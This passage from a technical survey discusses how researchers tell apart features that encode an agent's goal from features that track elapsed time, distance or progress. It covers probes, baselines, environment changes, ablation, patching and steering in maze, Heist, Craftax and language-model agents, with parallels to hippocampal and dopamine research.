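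An agent may also take more steps than the shortest path requires. Bohlinger and Peters point out that their learned distances describe what the agent can currently do. If a mouse always explores the same dead end before turning back, the cheese may be 10 steps away by the shortest path but 16 steps away for that mouse, and a value feature would track the 16. A researcher can estimate this expected travel time by running the policy many times from the same state and averaging the step counts. Using the remaining steps of a single episode is easier, but that count is affected by chance events the agent could not have foreseen.

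Actions with the same travel time can also differ in value. Bohlinger and Peters compare two actions that reach a goal in exactly 200 steps whenever they succeed. One succeeds in 90% of attempts and the other in 10%. The training term that matches distance to travel time uses only successful attempts, so it gives both actions the same target distance. With γ = 0.999, and counting a failure as an arrival at step 1,000, the average discount is 0.77 for the reliable action and 0.41 for the unreliable one. Comparing situations with equal travel times and different success rates would therefore show whether a feature varies with travel time or value.

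In some tasks, the distance from the agent to the goal differs from the distance back. In Sokoban, for example, the player can push a box but cannot pull it. Breadth-first search outward from the goal works in an ordinary maze because the mouse can reverse every move. When some moves are one-way, the search has to trace moves backwards from the goal, or it will measure the distance from the goal to the agent.

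Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control*, trained a network to estimate distances that can differ between a trip and its return. In a block-pushing task, the network estimated a longer return trip for 92.76% of 20,000 pairs of moments from recorded episodes. In three other tasks the share was between 50% and 58%. These figures compare the network's estimates, not measured trip lengths. The researchers also treat the number of steps between two moments in a recording as a duration, not as the shortest time an agent would need for the trip. The learned distance had a rank correlation with recorded duration of 0.845 in the block-pushing task but only 0.221 in a task with a cube. A researcher who labels distance by counting back from the end of a recording may therefore be measuring something quite different from the distance an agent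 would use.

### Maps, plans and distance in GPT-OSS-20B

Most probes reverse the regression described above, using many activations at once to predict distance to the goal. The matching baseline therefore uses the step count to predict that distance.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran distance probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI language model. The model moved through grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, ranging from open rooms to mazes without loops. Before each move, it received the whole grid as text, with walls, its own position and the goal marked, then wrote out some reasoning and chose a direction. The researchers recorded its activations just before and just after this reasoning.

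They first trained a small neural network to decode a map from the activations. Given the activations and a square's coordinates, it predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. It was right about 70% of the time, while a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time on 11 × 11 grids. The decoded agent and goal were on average less than two squares from their true positions, even in the largest grids, but walls were much less clear. An observer could use such a map to estimate the straight-line distance between the agent and the goal, but not to find a reliable path around obstacles.

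On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded maps. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9% would have been optimal on the map. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as evidence that many mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The maps' accuracy fell from about 75% before reasoning to about 60% after.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves together. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.49% after, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its best result for getting all of the first five moves right was 7.3%, before reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline here, because a route through an open room often continues in the same direction for several squares.

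The distance probes predicted the length of the shortest path to the goal.

| Probe | Activations | R² | Mean error, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Before reasoning | 0.42 | 3.40 |
| Linear | After reasoning | 0.47 | 3.13 |
| Small neural network | Before reasoning | 0.40 | 3.16 |
| Small neural network | After reasoning | 0.36 | 2.67 |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning gives the model a more accurate representation of distance. The linear probe's results support this, since its mean error fell and its R² rose. The neural network's mean error also fell, to 2.67 steps, the lowest figure, but its R² fell too. R² penalises large errors more heavily than mean error does, so the network probably made smaller errors on most grids and larger ones on a few.

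The study has no time-only baseline and does not hold elapsed time fixed. The design still mostly controls for elapsed time, because each prompt contains only the current grid, with no step number and no record of earlier moves for the model to count. Grid size is a more serious confound. Larger grids have longer paths on average, and the researchers found that the activations encode grid size very precisely. A baseline that received the grid size and the straight-line distance would show how much the probes add.

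These grids also had only one goal, so the probes could not separate the distance to a marked square from the distance to the place the model was trying to reach. Some other grids in the same study, which contained a key that opened nothing, would allow that comparison. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. Measuring the distance to both the key and the goal would test whether the activations follow the model's actual destination when it moves toward the key.

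There is limited evidence that the model uses the decoded information. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while replacing them in every layer always did. The information therefore matters somewhere in the network, but the experiment does not show that the model uses the specific activations that the probes read.

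### A hidden state against a step count

*Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) includes a time-only baseline. Mehta and Datta studied Llama-3.1-70B, a language model, as it carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation. Early in each task, they asked the model to write a plan. They then gave it two versions of the same history of actions and observations, one with the request and plan and one without, and measured how far apart the model's activations in the two versions were just before each action. They call this difference the contrast.

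Averaged over 15 layers, the contrast fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. This drop does not show that the model forgot its plan, because its later messages can restate parts of the plan and those messages appear in both histories. The two histories also differ in length and token positions. In an exploratory test of another model, Qwen3, the contrast grew over time.

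A quantity that falls so steeply is easy to predict from the step number alone, so the researchers compared a linear probe with a baseline that used only the step number and its square. The probe was trained to predict the contrast in one layer from that layer's activations. The data covered 1,360 steps from 80 tasks, excluding the first action after the plan, and each round of testing held out 16 complete tasks. The probe had an average R² of 0.847, compared with 0.575 for the baseline.

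Mehta and Datta also report a partial R² of 0.566, "after residualizing that baseline", but give no formula. The usual formula gives a different figure:

(0.847 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) = 0.64

Averaging over the five rounds cannot explain the gap, because the scores varied too little between rounds. The researchers may have subtracted the baseline's predictions and trained another probe on what was left, which could give a different result on new tasks. The usual formula is also only approximate here, because it assumes that the larger model receives the step number directly, and this probe received only activations. However, a separate regression recovered the step number from the same layer with an R² of 0.978. With either figure, the activations predict much that the baseline misses.

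The baseline could have been stronger. A quadratic curve fits poorly when the contrast drops sharply and then levels off, whereas a separate average for each step would capture any pattern that depends on time alone. Tasks at the same step can also differ in how much text the model has processed, which was also a problem for the probes on coding agents. Adding token position to the baseline would address this. The researchers also chose the layer using the full set of tasks, which may have raised the probe's score somewhat.

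In another test by Mehta and Datta, a classifier separated early steps from later ones with an AUROC of 1.000. The labels were based on the step number, so the step number alone would have given the same score. Comparing the probe with the step count on held-out tasks is much more informative, but there the probe predicts the effect of keeping a plan in the history. It could therefore beat the step count without encoding the goal or the distance to it.

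## Changing the environment to separate goal, time and progress

In recorded episodes, the mouse's behaviour makes elapsed time correlate with remaining distance. A researcher who controls the environment can remove this correlation, for example by placing the mouse 10, 20 or 30 steps from the cheese in one maze, holding it there for 0, 10 or 20 steps, and then reading the feature. If all nine combinations are equally common, time and distance are uncorrelated.

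Changing the environment can make the estimate much more precise. When episode lengths vary by only about 4%, the correlation between distance and elapsed time makes the standard error of the distance coefficient 7.1 times larger. Other things being equal, recorded data would then need about 50 times as many independent readings to match the experiment's precision.

Experiments also remove confounds that nobody has measured. Here the near and far readings come from the same maze, so a feature that detects large mazes can no longer be mistaken for one that tracks distance.

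### Six changes and their predicted effects

In the table below, progress is the fraction of the route from start to goal that the mouse has covered. Goal identity is the object or place the mouse is pursuing. No study seems to have tested one network feature under all six changes, so the entries are predictions.

| Change | Clock | Distance to the goal | Progress | Goal identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
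| Start the mouse nearer or further away and read the feature at the first step | Same | Differs | Same (zero) | Same |
| Hold the mouse still for 10 steps | Rises by 10 | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Teleport the mouse 10 squares along its route | No jump | Drops by 10 | Jumps up | Stays |
| Move the goal 10 squares further away | No jump | Jumps by 10 | Drops | Stays |
| Replace the goal with another object that the mouse also pursues | No jump | Stays | Stays | Changes |
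| Remove the goal | No jump | Undefined | Undefined | Depends on what the mouse does next |

The forced wait isolates elapsed time. A teleport changes distance and progress together, while the varied starts separate them. A feature that mixes two quantities, such as time and goal, will respond in more rows than the column for either quantity alone predicts.

Other measures of progress behave differently. The elapsed fraction t/T rises during a forced wait, because the wait adds time without changing the distance. A progress signal read from the scene, as in the robot policy π0.5, would already differ at the first step, because a start beside the cheese looks like a late stage of an episode.

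The goal-identity column is correct only if the mouse keeps its destination unless the researcher replaces or removes it. The researcher has to check this by letting each episode continue and seeing where the mouse goes. Teleporting the mouse toward the cheese could make it switch its destination from the corner to the cheese, since the mouse in Mini and colleagues' study chose the cheese more often when the cheese was close. If the mouse switches, a goal feature should change too.

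Removing the cheese while the mouse is heading to the corner is a better test for a goal feature than replacing the goal, because a feature that only detects cheese would also change when the goal is replaced and the cheese disappears. If the cheese is removed on the way to the corner, a feature that encodes its location should lose its signal, while a feature for the mouse's goal should stay the same. Changing a word in an instruction allows a similar test. When π0.5 ignored a swapped word and reached for the original fruit, a goal feature should have stayed the same even though a feature that detected the word should have changed.

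A memoryless agent that is forced to wait receives the same image at every step, so all its activations stay the same. The wait therefore cannot expose a feature that estimates time from the scenery, which the CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels seemed to have. A better test for such agents is to move the goal without changing the scenery around the agent, which should change a distance feature but not a scenery-based clock. A recurrent agent can keep computing while it waits. The Sokoban agent's decoded plans improved while it stood still, so a feature that changes during a wait is not necessarily a clock.

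### Levels that distinguish two goals

Waits and teleports cannot separate the two goals if the cheese is in the corner, because the mouse's behaviour fits both however long it waits and wherever it starts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define precisely which levels can separate a proxy goal from the intended one. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a return on the intended goal that is more than C below the best possible. When C = 0, every level is one or the other.

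When the cheese is in the corner of a maze, the goals of reaching the cheese and reaching the corner give the same labels and distances at every step. Any probe, regression or AUROC therefore gives the same result for both goals, however many episodes it uses. Mini and colleagues could test whether their channels encoded the cheese's location only because they took replacement activations from mazes where the cheese was elsewhere.

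The definition is one-sided because it concerns only whether the reward ever penalises the proxy goal during training. Suppose the cheese lies halfway along the only route to the corner, and the episode continues after the mouse eats it. Every optimal route to the corner also collects the cheese as early as possible, so the level is non-distinguishing. But an observer who sees the mouse stop after eating the cheese can tell that it is not pursuing the corner. For interpreting features, a level is uninformative only if the two goals require the same behaviour throughout.

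Changing the number of objects in a level can also distinguish goals. In one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' tasks, an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that keeps collecting keys after it has enough to open every chest is treating keys as a goal. A feature that counts keys measures progress in the training levels, and only levels with more keys than chests would show whether that feature also drives the agent to collect more.

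For a maze task, the researchers built 122 levels with the same walls and starting square, moving only the cheese. They used them to map the cheese positions at which an agent still earned a high return. The same design would suit a feature test. At the first step, the elapsed time is zero and the distance to the corner is the same in all 122 levels, so any difference in a feature must come from the cheese's position, which also determines the agent's distance from the cheese.

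The experiments also measured what share of distinguishing levels an agent needs in training to learn the intended goal. With ordinary training, the mouse kept misgeneralizing until about 10% of its training levels had the cheese away from the corner. In another task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% distinguishing levels was enough.

A researcher who doesn't know which proxy goal to test for could search for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a training method that uses this kind of search. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is far from the corner, so a program that looks for high-regret levels can find distinguishing ones without any prior guess about corners. In their experiments, such programs generally picked distinguishing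 levels more often than chance, except in the key task when the program had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own past results. The search could also supply test levels for a finished agent, but the researcher would have to set aside levels where the agent just got stuck.

### Testing what an agent prefers

Before looking for a goal feature, a researcher needs independent evidence of what the agent pursues, because the goal used in training is an unreliable guide. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* uses behavioural tests to get this evidence. It first analyses 108 agents, each trained to reach one kind of object or two kinds in succession. Each test maze contains two objects drawn from 24 combinations of colour and shape, some of which never appeared in training, giving 276 possible pairs. Each agent runs 100 episodes per pair, and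 the researchers record how often it reaches each object first and how often it reaches neither within 200 steps.

They then fit one score per object, so that the probability of preferring A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1 point above B, the model predicts a preference for A 73% of the time. If B is also 1 point above C, the model must predict a preference for A over C 88% of the time. An agent with no consistent preferences would violate such predictions. Scores fitted on three quarters of the data correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would reach more often. The training of these 108 agents had not required this consistency, since their training mazes contained only one object at a time.

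The agents' preferences often depended on more than the goal they were last trained on. Shape tended to matter more than colour, and preferences learned in the first stage of training persisted through the second. An agent last trained on crosses might therefore still head for diamonds. If a researcher labelled all its episodes "pursuing a cross", a feature that correctly tracked the agent's goal would appear inaccurate.

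Preference scores also let researchers separate goal features from object detectors. Suppose an agent reliably prefers crosses to diamonds and diamonds to rings. It pursues the diamond in a maze that also contains a ring, but ignores it in a maze that also contains a cross. A diamond detector should be active in both mazes, but a feature for pursuing the diamond should be active only in the first. To keep time and distance the same, the researcher can place the two objects equally far from the start and read the feature at the first step. The test works even for a memoryless agent, because the two mazes produce different images.

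The share of episodes in which the agent reaches neither object is a useful check on competence, though a high share could mean either that the agent got lost or that neither object was its goal. If an agent chose between the objects at random in 100 episodes, the share for each object would have a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a 55% to 45% split is weak evidence of a preference.

### Time cells on a treadmill

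Neuroscientists have had to separate time from distance when interpreting neural activity in animals. The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains neurons called time cells, which fire at particular moments while an animal's location and behaviour stay nearly constant. But if the animal runs in place at a steady speed, a neuron that tracks the distance run would fire at the same moments.

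Kraus, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Hippocampal "time cells"*, separated time from distance by having rats run on a treadmill at speeds that varied between runs, from 35 to 49 cm per second. A water port kept each rat's head in one place. A neuron that tracks time might fire 5 seconds into every run, while a neuron that tracks distance and fires after 175 cm would fire at 5 seconds on the slowest runs and at about 3.6 seconds on the fastest. Both time and distance strongly influenced most of the neurons, and only some followed one alone.

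The treadmill stopped after a fixed time in some sessions and after a fixed distance in others. In *Flexible coding of time or distance in hippocampal cells*, Abramson, Kraus and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the recordings to compare the two kinds of session. They classified each neuron by whether its firing was more consistent in time or in distance, so even a neuron that responded to both got a single label. In fixed-distance sessions, 298 of 444 neurons (67%) counted as distance cells, and in fixed-time sessions, 159 of 235 (68%) counted as time cells. Three of the six rats did only one kind of session, so the difference between sessions may partly reflect differences between animals.

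The rats received water when the treadmill stopped. As Abramson and colleagues point out, elapsed time therefore predicted progress toward the reward in the fixed-time sessions, and distance run predicted it in the fixed-distance sessions. The neurons may have followed whichever quantity better predicted the reward. An artificial agent could similarly develop a clock when its episodes always last 40 steps and a distance signal when its routes always cover 40 squares. A feature that seems to track time in an agent trained in one environment might track distance in an agent trained in another.

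The shape of a signal is also not enough to identify what it encodes. In *Time or distance encoding by hippocampal neurons via heterogeneous ramping rates*, Heldman, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave mice virtual-reality tasks that required them to track time or distance, and found neurons that encoded either quantity by ramping up or down.

### Dopamine ramps in virtual reality

Dopamine in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in motivation, often rises over several seconds as an animal approaches a reward. Some researchers took this ramp to represent value. Kim, Malik and colleagues (2019), in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, compared that explanation with an older one, that dopamine represents the reward prediction error:

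δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Before the reward arrives, the error is roughly the rate at which value is changing. Both explanations can produce a ramp. With V = γ^d, the error is zero at every step of a direct route until the goal, so the error can ramp only if value climbs more steeply than γ^d near the goal.

The researchers fixed each mouse's head in place in front of a virtual corridor, which moved at a constant speed whether or not the mouse ran. The mouse received a drop of water at the end of the corridor. On some trials, the researchers moved the scene forward abruptly, paused it or changed its speed.

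| Change | Prediction if dopamine tracks value | Prediction if it tracks prediction error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long or short teleport to the same place | Steps up to the same level after both | Brief spike, larger after the long one | Brief spikes, 2.25 and 1.35 times the ramp's usual peak |
| Pause of 5 seconds | Stays level | Falls to baseline | Fell to baseline, then spiked when the scene moved again |
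| Double or half speed | Same peak | Higher peak when fast, lower when slow | Higher when fast, lower when slow |

The value model and the prediction-error model fitted the data from ordinary trials about equally well, but the prediction-error model fitted the data from manipulated trials far better. Additional ordinary trials might never have separated the two explanations. Kim and colleagues published the final version of the work in *Cell* in 2020.

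The pause was the weakest of these tests because, as the researchers note, value could also have fallen if the mouse took the pause to mean the trial was over. They therefore relied on the whole pattern of results.

Later work supports the prediction-error account but also shows that getting closer to a reward is not always enough to produce a dopamine ramp. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error* also explains ramps during virtual navigation with a prediction-error model. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, mice ran down a virtual hallway, and the ramps appeared only when the intervals between trials were short.

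The experimental designs are easier to apply to artificial agents than the finding about dopamine. In standard actor-critic training, the training code computes the prediction error outside the network, from the critic's estimates, so the network doesn't need a feature for it. But the network might have a feature that tracks how fast the agent is approaching its goal, which would be hard to notice in a maze where the mouse always moves one square per step. Letting the mouse move two squares per action would test for such a feature.

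Simulated agents also allow a cleaner comparison than animals do. A researcher can save the maze and the network's memory at step 20, then continue the episode twice, once with a teleport and once without. Both runs have the same history, so any difference in the feature at the next step comes from the teleport.

### When the agent has never seen such a change

The main weakness of these experiments is that they may put the agent in situations unlike those it was trained on. A network can respond arbitrarily to unfamiliar inputs, so a feature's value might jump after a teleport just because the teleport is unfamiliar.

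One check is a sham teleport, which moves the mouse to a different square at the same distance from its goal. A distance feature should stay the same, whereas a feature that responds to the sudden change of view should jump again. Kim and colleagues used a related control in mice that had not learned the task, and found that the break in the scene alone did not change dopamine activity. They also found that larger water rewards produced larger responses to the same teleport, which surprise at the scene alone would not explain. For an agent, the equivalent would be to repeat the whole analysis, including the choice of feature, on an untrained network and see whether the result disappears.

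The researcher can also make the changes more familiar to the agent. A memoryless agent cannot detect a teleport because it sees only its new position, which may be an ordinary one. For a recurrent agent, the researcher can start a fresh episode at the landing square as a comparison without the jump, although this also resets the agent's memory. Short waits may already occur in training. In the mazes of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that walks into a wall stays in place for that step, so a forced wait of a step or two resembles something it has experienced.

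Behaviour after the change is another check. Kim and colleagues' mice adjusted their licking and running to the new location, which suggests they knew where they were. If a teleported mouse wanders or gets stuck more often than usual, its features are poor evidence of how it normally works. Activations can be abnormal even when behaviour is competent, so the researcher should also compare them with those from ordinary episodes. For a sparse-autoencoder unit, an unusually high reconstruction error suggests that the autoencoder no longer describes the network well.

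If these checks fail, the researcher can train a new agent with waits and teleports included. As long as the cheese stays in the corner, this widens the agent's experience without showing it which goal is intended. Adding mazes with the cheese elsewhere would be riskier because it could remove the proxy goal under study. Even waits and teleports may change the features the agent learns. Random waits make a step count a worse guide to the remaining distance, so the new agent might lack a feature for elapsed time that the original had.

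## Editing the feature and watching the agent

Forced waits and teleports test how a feature responds to changes in the mouse's situation. A researcher can also edit the feature itself while the mouse is running, without changing the maze, and watch what the mouse does. A claim that a feature encodes a goal needs evidence from such edits, but a change in behaviour isn't enough, because an agent can also act on a step count. The most informative result is that the mouse competently navigates to a different destination chosen by the researcher. A drop in its success rate is much weaker evidence, since almost any damage to the network could cause one.

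### Removing the feature

The simplest edit is ablation, which replaces a feature's value with an uninformative one and lets the rest of the network run as usual. Many researchers use zero, but if a feature normally ranges from 5 to 8, the later layers have never received a zero from it, and the mouse may get stuck for that reason alone. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, warns that zero ablation takes a network outside its normal range by construction.

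Replacing the feature with its average is milder, but the result depends on what the researcher averages over. Suppose a feature rises from 0 to 40 during each episode. Fixing it at its overall average of 20 removes all its information, including the step count. Replacing it at each step with its average at that step over many episodes keeps the step count but removes whatever distinguishes one episode from another, including the goal. If the mouse behaves normally with the step-by-step average but not with the overall one, it probably uses the feature as a clock. When all episodes have the same length, the step-by-step average also preserves the remaining distance. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, used a similar pair of averages on an image classifier and found that one of the internal quantities they froze acted mostly as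 a fixed profile over positions in the image.

A feature can correlate strongly with an outcome even though removing it has no matching effect. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested the small language model GPT-2 on 300 sentences in which one person hands something to another. The model had to name the recipient. One sparse-autoencoder unit was on average 56 times more active on failed sentences than on successful ones, but it was nearly inactive unless the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about keys and only 19 of the other 255.

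If the unit had caused these failures, ablating it should have raised accuracy on the keys sentences. Accuracy instead fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one sentence. The unit seems to detect a word that accompanies failure, much as a step counter can detect long episodes. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated only one unit in one layer, so several units may share the effect, or the failures may start earlier in the network.

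Ablating one feature may also have little effect because other features compensate for its loss. When Kousar and Zia removed all the blocks of one type from their classifiers, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the damage from removing each block alone. A mouse that still finds the cheese without channel 55 might likewise be relying on the other cheese channels.

### Edits of equal size

When an ablation changes behaviour, the cause may be the size of the disturbance rather than the information lost. Kousar and Zia tested this by comparing each ablation with a disturbance of the same size in the same place, made by shuffling the coordinates of the original change. In the smallest of their MambaVision classifiers, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled disturbances lowered it by nearly the same amount, with a 90% interval of −0.044 to +0.016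 points for the average difference. In another network, DeiT-Small, removing a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled disturbance did, so the comparison can detect when the lost information matters.

For the mouse, the control is to push the activations in random directions by the same amount as the real edit. Ablating a random direction is not enough because it changes almost nothing. In a layer with 10,000 coordinates, the activation vector's component along a random direction is typically about 1% of the vector's length. Researchers should also test many random directions, since their effects vary widely, as they did in the Sokoban agent.

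Random directions rarely resemble anything the network produces by itself, so editing other real features is a stricter control. Ahmed and colleagues used both controls on the robot policy OpenVLA. They clamped one named sparse unit at a time, holding it at a large value while the robot ran. For 12 of 14 motion features, such as "arm moves down next", this raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Clamping other units or random directions barely moved the arm in that direction.

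On π0.5, clamping the unit named for movement along +x made such steps less common, lowering their share from 0.36 to 0.06, compared with 0.48 for random units. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions, because steering along any direction that predicted the same decision, including those from trained probes, made that decision less likely. Increasing a direction that predicts "cheese" could therefore send the mouse to the corner. Anyone who steers with a probe's direction should try both signs before concluding that the network ignores it.

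### Copying the feature from another run

Activation patching copies a feature's reading from a donor run into a receiver run. The patch can cover a whole layer, one neuron or one direction, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains. A common score is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

(patched − receiver) / (donor − receiver)

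If the mouse goes up at a fork with probability 0.1 in the receiver, 0.9 in the donor and 0.7 after patching, the score is 0.75. The score exceeds 1 if patching moves the probability past the donor's, and falls below 0 if patching moves it away from the donor's.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends runs that differ in a controlled way and warns that a patch can carry correlated variables along with the intended one. When testing a claim about goals, these correlated variables are time and distance. For example, a patch from a donor heading for the cheese at step 30 may also transfer its step count to a receiver at step 10. The researcher can use forced waits and different starting positions to make donors that differ from the receiver in only one respect. The predictions below assume that the mouse's behaviour depends on the feature.

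| Donor differs from receiver only in | Goal feature | Step counter | Distance feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Mouse takes the donor's destination | No change | No change |
| Elapsed time | No change | Mouse may hurry or slow down | No change |
| Distance to the goal | No change | No change | Mouse may change its pace or caution |

Mini and colleagues used this logic for location when they compared donors with the cheese in the same place and in a different place.

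Patching and ablation can give different results for the same feature. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that copying any one of several features can be enough to flip a decision even though removing any one of them is not. For example, suppose the mouse goes to the cheese when two features add up to more than zero. In a corner-bound run each is −0.5, for a total of −1. Setting one to zero leaves −0.5, and the mouse still goes to the corner, so ablating either feature alone would not reveal that it affects the decision. In a cheese-bound run each is +1. Copying one of these into the corner-bound run gives a total of +0.5, and the mouse turns toward the cheese.

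A patch can also give a misleading result. Kousar and Zia cite a finding by Makelov and colleagues that patching a direction can change a network's behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway. The feature then affects behaviour in the experiment but not in ordinary runs.

A patch may change an agent's behaviour almost perfectly without changing its goal. In experiments on π0.5, researchers recorded activations during one task and injected them into the part of the network that produces actions while the robot faced the scene for another task. The robot performed the recorded task's movement in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, but it moved to fixed positions in the workspace regardless of where the objects in the new scene were, so the patch had transferred only a movement. Similarly, a mouse patched with "up, up, right" would reach the cheese from one starting square and miss it from the next.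 To show that a patch changes the goal, researchers therefore need to move the start or the destination after choosing the patch.

### Steering toward a chosen goal

To steer the agent, the researcher sets the feature to a chosen value, or adds a chosen direction to the activations, at every step. Editing one activation was often enough to redirect the maze agent, and other researchers have edited the goal of a robot policy that follows written instructions. An edit may be too small to have any effect or large enough to break the policy, so the researcher should choose its size using one set of mazes and measure its effect on another.

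To check that the steered mouse can still navigate, the researcher compares it with unedited mice that were already heading for the same corner. Suppose 95% of the unedited mice reach the corner, in 20 steps on average. If 90% of steered mice get there in an average of 21 steps, their navigation is intact. If only 40% get there, in an average of 35 steps, many may just be wandering, which sometimes brings a mouse to the corner by chance.

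The researcher should also repeat the edit at several moments, such as the first step, halfway along the route and just before arrival. Editing a goal feature should redirect the mouse at each of these moments, as long as the mouse has time to reach the new goal and still uses the feature. If the edit works only after a particular subtask, the feature more likely encodes the stage of the task. Editing a clock feature would often have a larger effect near the time limit, when the number of steps left matters most.

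### When editing a clock changes the destination

Some agents would behave very differently if a researcher edited their sense of time. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible before a time limit, and gave it the remaining time as an input. It learned to hop forward efficiently and then throw itself forward at the end to gain extra distance, which the researchers call a "photo finish". If someone changed the input in the middle of a run to indicate that time was nearly up, the robot would probably leap and fall. It would travel much less far, even though it was still trying to cover as much distance as possible.

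Editing an agent's count of the steps left could even send it competently to a different place. For example, an agent might have a reward of 50 ten steps away and a reward of 20 two steps away in the other direction, with a penalty of 1 per step and an episode that ends at either reward. With 12 steps left, an agent that tracks the time should go for the larger reward, which is worth 40 after penalties, compared with 18 for the smaller one. With five steps left, it can reach only the smaller one. Changing its count from 12 to five would therefore redirect it without harming its navigation.

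Redirecting the agent supports the claim that a feature encodes a goal only if the researcher can choose the destination independently of distance and time. Here the researcher could swap the two rewards, so that the 50 is two steps away and the 20 is ten steps away. Setting a feature that encodes time remaining to five steps would now send the agent to the 50, the only reward it could reach in that time, whereas a feature that encoded "go for the 20" would still send it to the 20.

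### Redirecting the Heist agent

In Heist, one of the Procgen games, the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in turn, each of which opens a lock, and then reach a gem. Researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers on the game for about 800 million steps. It learned the order so firmly that in a maze with no locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem, it still went for the blue key first about 93% of the time.

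To look for a target feature, the researchers put the agent at the base of a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. They recorded a single run and made four versions of the image at every step, with the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem in the same place. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different average levels, although the researchers had expected separate channels for separate objects. Over the run, each channel's responses to the four objects rose and fell together, with average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two of the later layers.

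If the level identifies the target, shifting the level should change the target. The experiment used a cross-shaped maze with an object in each arm. The objects were shuffled between trials, and the same constant was added to every activation in a layer.

| Layer | Constant added | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| Last convolutional layer | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
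| Last convolutional layer | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| Second convolutional layer | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |

The edit redirected the agent from blue to green without making it less competent. Because the objects were shuffled, a preference for one arm cannot explain the switch. Other methods, including the kind of steering that had worked on the maze agent, were far less effective. But the researchers could not predict which constant would select which object, and their best results came from trying many constants. A useful control would be to add 4.8 to a random half of the activations and subtract it from the rest, which would disturb the layer by the same amount but hardly shift its average.

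It is harder to tell whether the level encodes the target or the stage of the key order. In training, the green key is the next target only after the agent has collected the blue one, so a feature for "pursue green" and a feature for "one key done" would behave identically. The average level in one channel of the last convolutional layer also rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode, jumping each time the agent collected an object, as a measure of task progress would.

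The four T-maze images at each step share the same layout, agent position, elapsed time and distance to the object, so none of these can explain the difference in activation. The stage of the task still could, because an image whose only object is a green key looks like a level in which the blue key is gone. Colour could too, because different pixels can change a channel's average activation even if the channel has nothing to do with targets.

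The researchers favour the explanation that a positive shift makes the activations look like those of a later stage, when the green key is the next target. If so, increasing the shift should select the red key and then the gem. In the last layer, however, a negative shift selected the red key, and the researchers are unsure why. Training a new agent on levels with varying key orders would distinguish stage from target, because each key would then be the next target at every stage in some levels.

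The channel's activations were strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they faded as it collected the objects there. When the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. This is stronger evidence than the large shifts because zero is within the channel's normal range. When the objects were shuffled, the agent still avoided the cleared regions whatever they contained, so the activations mark places to visit rather than a particular object. Their average over the whole maze roughly tracks how much work remains, so a researcher who looks only at the average could mistake a map of destinations for a measure of progress.

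### Retargeting the Craftax agent

Steering did not work on an agent trained to play Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft that rewards achievements such as gathering resources and making tools. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights and a memory of past observations. Researchers trained linear probes on its activations to predict which of several goals it was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation, since the surroundings and inventory often make the best next step obvious. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

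In Sokoban, by contrast, Bush and colleagues found before trying any edits that probes on the agent's memory far outperformed probes on the raw board. The Craftax researchers concluded that their agent does not appear to represent goals explicitly, but their evidence supports only a weaker claim. When the observation already reveals the goal, equal probe scores for the observation and the network cannot show whether the network also represents it. The failed steering tested only linear directions found by probes, and the inverted directions in π0.5 show how such a direction can predict a decision without producing it.

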